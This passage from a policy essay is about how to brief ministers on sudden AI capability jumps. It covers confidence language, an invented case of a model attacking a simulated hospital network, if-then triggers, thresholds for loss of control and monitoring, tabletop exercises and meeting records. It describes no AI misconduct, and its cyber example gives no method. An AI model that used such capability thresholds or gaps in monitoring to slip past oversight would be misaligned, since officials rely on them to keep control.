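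The National Intelligence University reported in 2019 that confusion had continued despite this rule, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default. It gave the example of a judgement, made with "low confidence", that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour. This makes no sense, because analysts with so little to go on can't be almost certain. An AI briefing may do better to give a range and explain in plain words why it is wide.

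The directive's likelihood scale can also mislead readers. It defines "unlikely" as 20–45%, so an analyst can correctly call a 25% chance of a disastrous attack unlikely. "Very likely" starts at 80% on this scale but at 90% on the climate panel's, so an official who reads both kinds of report needs the numbers.

An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, criticizes the directive for listing relevance to the decision maker only fifth among its nine standards. But the directive forbids analysts to shape their assessments to promote a policy. That rule is hard to reconcile with Wei's advice to point to policy options. To resolve this, the evaluator could supply the finding and the probabilities, and a policy adviser could add the options and costs.

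Company boards could use most of these rules too. Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) agreed that the ideas behind the directive apply outside government.

### The meaning that readers keep

Readers forget most of a briefing's details but keep its "gist", the simple meaning they took from it. Schwartz and Waters (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, drawing on earlier research into communication between experts and lay people. They argue that extra technical detail can make a result harder to interpret, and that leaders need a simple, usable sense of its value and risk. For example, a hospital manager can't work out from an "11% hallucination rate" alone what it is 11% of, for whom or under which conditions.

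Their paper introduces FRAME, a project that studies how people use AI in realistic settings and offers paid services to organisations. The paper mentions gist only briefly and reports no experiment on it. Still, a writer can use the idea to quickly check a briefing before sending it, by giving a colleague a minute to read it and then asking what it said.

Schwartz and Waters also compare most current AI tests to clinical trials, which show what a drug does under controlled conditions but not what happens once the public uses it. On the day a company announces a jump, officials usually have only evidence from controlled tests. A briefing can include this limitation and an estimate of when evidence from real use might arrive.

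### One invented result, written three ways

In this invented example, a government institute tests whether a new AI model called Heron can carry out a 24-step attack on a simulated hospital network. Heron completes the attack in 8 of 20 attempts and averages 19 steps per attempt, while the previous best model completed it once in 20 attempts and averaged 15 steps. The institute estimates a 25% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on the country's hospitals in the next year.

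The first briefing would probably produce too little reaction.

> Our latest evaluation of Heron, a new AI model, shows continued progress in cyber skills. On a 24-step simulated attack, Heron completed 19 steps on average, compared with 15 for the previous best model. These results are somewhat uncertain, and the simulation differs from a real network. A serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals in the next year remains unlikely.

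Everything in it is accurate. But the average doesn't show that complete takeovers rose from one to eight, and "some uncertainty" lowers readers' trust without telling them how large the uncertainty is. "Unlikely" is the correct word for 25% on the American scale, but it sounds like a reason to do nothing. The last sentence gives the minister nothing to decide.

The second would probably produce too much reaction.

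> AI can now take over a hospital network without human help. A new model, Heron, is eight times as successful as any earlier model and is months ahead of expectations. It could bring hospitals across the country to a standstill. The threat is growing exponentially, and ministers must act now.

This one leaves out the simulation, the lack of defenders and Heron's 12 failures. "Eight times" is correct, but it depends on the earlier model's single success. If that model had succeeded twice, Heron would be "four times as successful". The improvement itself is probably real, since luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. "Act now" doesn't name an action, so an alarmed minister might order hospitals to disconnect systems that patients depend on.

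The third gives the minister enough to make a decision.

> Hospitals should install software fixes faster, because criminals may soon have an AI model that can take over a poorly defended network. In our tests, a new model called Heron took over an undefended, simulated hospital network in 8 of 20 attempts. The previous best model did so in 1 of 20. Heron is about six months ahead of the trend in cyber skills (90% interval: 2 to 11 months). Its developer gave us access but did not choose the tests. Heron started inside the network, and we have not tested whether it can break in from outside or get past security staff. Forty approved companies can use Heron now. In our judgement, criminals will have a similar model in three to nine months. We put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on our hospitals in the next year at 25% (range: 10% to 40%), up from 5% in December. Few such attacks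 have happened, so this estimate could change a lot. We need a decision by 12 March on whether hospitals must install urgent fixes within 14 days instead of 60. The rule would cost £6 million and prevent about half of the £150 million damage we would expect from an attack, so it is worth the cost if the chance of an attack is above 8%. We will update this briefing on 9 April, or sooner if a freely downloadable model takes over the same network.

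The break-even figure, 8%, shows why the test matters. In December the estimated chance of an attack was 5%, so the faster deadline was not worth its cost. Now even the bottom of the range, 10%, is above break-even. The minister can therefore decide without knowing whether 25% is exactly right, and someone who thinks the true chance is 3% can see where they disagree.

The distance from trend helps the ministry check its other plans, and the interval warns against moving every deadline by exactly six months.

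### How much support each element has

In the table, "experiments" means that studies on other subjects support including the element. "Practice" means that professional standards require it, which shows that writers can include it but not that it improves decisions.

| Element | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main message first | Practice | ICD 203 requires it |
| Old and new results side by side | Experiments | US officials responded more to differences in impact when they saw two versions together |
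| Counts, such as 8 of 20 | Experiments, indirect | Online workers distinguished precise from imprecise studies better with sample sizes than with intervals |
| Distance from trend in months | Experiments, by analogy | Students judged the growth of an epidemic better in time than in cases |
| An interval | Experiments | Ranges cost little trust, though readers often overlook their width |
| What was not tested | Practice | Intelligence and AI reporting standards both ask for gaps in the evidence |
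| Who could use the capability, and when | Reasonable advice | The danger depends on who has access |
| A probability in numbers | Experiments | Readers misjudge phrases such as "very likely" |
| A decision with a probability | Experiments, from a game | Students who saw both a recommendation and a probability did well |
| A break-even probability | Reasonable advice | It shows whether a low probability is high enough to act on |
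| Date of the next update | Reasonable advice | A new checkpoint or a better harness can change the result |

These studies mostly tested one element at a time, so they don't show that the combination works. The third briefing takes about a minute to read but contains more than 20 figures, and a tired minister may remember none of them, so its first sentence has to make sense alone. If the briefing had to be halved, the interval around the trend could move to an appendix, but the missing defenders and the decision would need to stay in the main text.

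### Agreeing decisions in advance

Ministers can make some decisions before a jump happens, while they have time to debate them. To do this, they need indicators, which are measurements that someone watches, and triggers, which are values that start an agreed response. AI developers already use a version of this called "if-then commitments". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that will add security, access controls and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that such a commitment settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when they will need to.

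*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), RAND's review of AI forecasting, recommends that governments adopt triggers for rethinking their plans. It suggests two examples: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed and checked it.) The first trigger needs to specify a success rate, or officials could disagree for months about whether a model had met it.

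Sarma and colleagues also match the trigger to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, even before its release, because a dangerous capability matters as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, though governments need to build the retraining and benefit systems years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. A result like Heron's would therefore justify repairing software faster, but not starting to retrain hospital staff.

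In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend basing thresholds on a better understanding of how a capability leads to harm. They consulted more than 20 experts and propose studying past attacks to find what had been holding attackers back. A leaked hacking tool helped the WannaCry attack of 2017 spread so widely, but so did North Korea's aims, the design of the British health service's computer systems and the growth of Bitcoin. A threshold based only on the tool would have missed most of these factors. They also recommend separate analyses for states, criminals and terrorists, since the same model may add little to a state's abilities but a great deal to a small gang's.

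Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

Test results are noisy, so a ministry may want to hear about a capability well before it has to act. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability below the one for unacceptable risk. Suppose the hospital ministry had decided to act if a model completed the attack in at least 5 of 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 25% would still score below 5 about 41% of the time by chance. If the institute also had to report any model that succeeded at least once, it would fail to report this model less than 1% of the time.

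### The objection that fixed triggers go stale

Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that start a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when a model reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

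Companies define similar capabilities differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two thresholds for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic's depended on whether a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much AI had sped up progress. A model could plausibly meet one threshold and not the other.

Measurable substitutes can also go out of date. The legal threshold of 10²⁶ training operations now misses some leading models, and backslashN (2026) worries in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this also undermines proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks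 in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing the limit.

It may also be unclear whether a company has met its own threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models. According to the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, the model itself had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but a government whose response depended on Anthropic "meeting the threshold" would not know whether to act.

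The main reply is that without fixed thresholds, gradual change may never prompt a decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), METR's policy director warned that giving up such yes-or-no thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect". Fixed thresholds also help people agree on what to do if a danger arrives, even if they disagree about when it will.

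Companies' commitments can also weaken under competition. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them. A government that relied on the company's threshold to trigger safeguards could lose that protection when several companies reached the capability at once.

A trigger avoids much of the problem if it requires officials to make a decision by a deadline rather than take a particular measure. They can then consider new circumstances but can't ignore the result. Gekker and colleagues add that the analysis behind a threshold needs regular updates, because attackers and defenders adapt to each other. The weakness of this compromise is that officials can easily postpone the decision to another meeting. A ministry could guard against that by agreeing on a default, for example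 that the 14-day rule takes effect after ten days unless the minister rejects it. This is only reasonable advice, but it means somebody has to defend a decision not to act.

### Live demonstrations and tabletop exercises

A demonstration of a model breaking into a computer is more vivid than the figure "8 of 20", but it shows only one attempt. If Heron succeeds 40% of the time, a live demonstration has a 60% chance of failing, and the audience may leave thinking the model is harmless. If the presenter plays a recording instead, they will naturally choose a successful run, and the audience may think the model always succeeds. Presenters can reduce both errors by showing one success, one failure, and then the results of all 20 attempts.

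In a tabletop exercise, officials receive news of an imaginary crisis and say what they would do. An exercise based on Heron might begin with a warning from the developer on a Friday evening, followed by an attack on one hospital and a false rumour about a second. It could reveal problems that a written briefing probably would not, such as that nobody present has the power to order software repairs, or that two departments each expect the other to call the hospitals.

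Gekker and colleagues recommend scenario exercises with technical, economic and political experts, in which participants record their reasoning and check which assumptions matter most. Sarma and colleagues want governments to make contingency plans for rapid AI progress, as defence planners do for wars they consider improbable. Both recommendations rest on professional experience rather than measured effects.

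In a related experiment, Brazilian mayors who attended a 45-minute session on tax letters were more likely to adopt the letters, so meeting decision makers in person can change policy. But other experiments show that people tend to find detailed stories more probable than simple ones. An official who has spent a day imagining an attack on a hospital may overestimate how likely one is, so organisers should say that they chose the scenario to test the response, not because they expect it to happen.

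### Who should give the briefing?

The developer usually knows the most about a new model, including results it hasn't published. It also sells the model, and may want quick approval, public attention or rules that hurt its competitors. These interests can lead it to exaggerate the danger or play it down, so officials can't correct for them by always assuming the same bias.

Under ICD 203, analysts should describe a source's access, motives and possible bias. A briefing can therefore use a company's claim if it states who made the claim and whether anyone else has checked it. For example, "The developer reports a 40% success rate, and we have not repeated the test" is useful to a minister, as is the third briefing's explanation of who chose the tests.

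Independent evaluators are better placed to present the main finding, though they need access to the model and have interests of their own. Wei says RAND's AI evaluation centres take no money from the industry, to protect their reputation with policymakers. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Its chief executive wants legislation to require such scrutiny (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Evaluators inside a company could tell a ministry about a capability months before the company announces it, but only if their contracts let them speak to officials without the company's permission.

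Secrecy makes independent checks harder and more important. When publishing the evidence would help attackers, a minister can still consult a second expert with the necessary clearance and ask them to write down what the public version leaves out. That way, the developer answering questions about the model isn't the only person in the room who has seen the results.

### Rules for closed-door meetings

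The Treasury's April meeting with bank executives left no written record, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's online forum. The article, by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's candidate at Cornell Law School, argues that the lack of a record leaves the banks legally exposed. Directors of companies registered in Delaware, for example, must make a good-faith effort to notice and respond to warnings about their most serious risks. If hackers later broke into one of the banks, shareholders could argue that its board had ignored a warning from the Treasury secretary, and neither side would have an official account of the warning.

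Shah wants financial regulators and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to issue joint guidance with four parts:

- **When to meet:** a credible assessment finds that a model is far better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting software weaknesses, the model has worked on software that regulated companies use, and normal channels are inadequate.
- **Who attends:** the chief executives of the most important banks and other major financial institutions, and of large energy and healthcare organisations that are exposed.
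- **What attendees receive:** a confidential written summary within a fixed time.
- **What attendees do next:** pass the summary to the board's risk committee, record their response and include the findings in their regular risk assessments.

Agencies have reasons to prefer unrecorded meetings. Opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain written records, and a record can become a precedent that limits what regulators can do next time. Shah replies that the April meeting had already limited the agencies' freedom, because the banks' lawyers were working out for themselves what the warning required. Without a summary, the agencies can't correct a lawyer who gets it wrong.

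That reply is convincing about misunderstandings but doesn't fully answer the worry about candour. An official who knows that a court may read every word might leave out an important but uncertain warning. A short summary of the finding, the evidence and the requested action would carry less of this risk than a transcript, and existing legal protection for bank supervision would help keep it confidential.

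The proposal is less useful to organisations that don't receive the briefing, such as a small bank or a local hospital. It requires no public statement, so they would still depend on leaks to learn that something was wrong. Regulators could send them a second version of the briefing that omits the technical details but lists which systems to repair first and by when.
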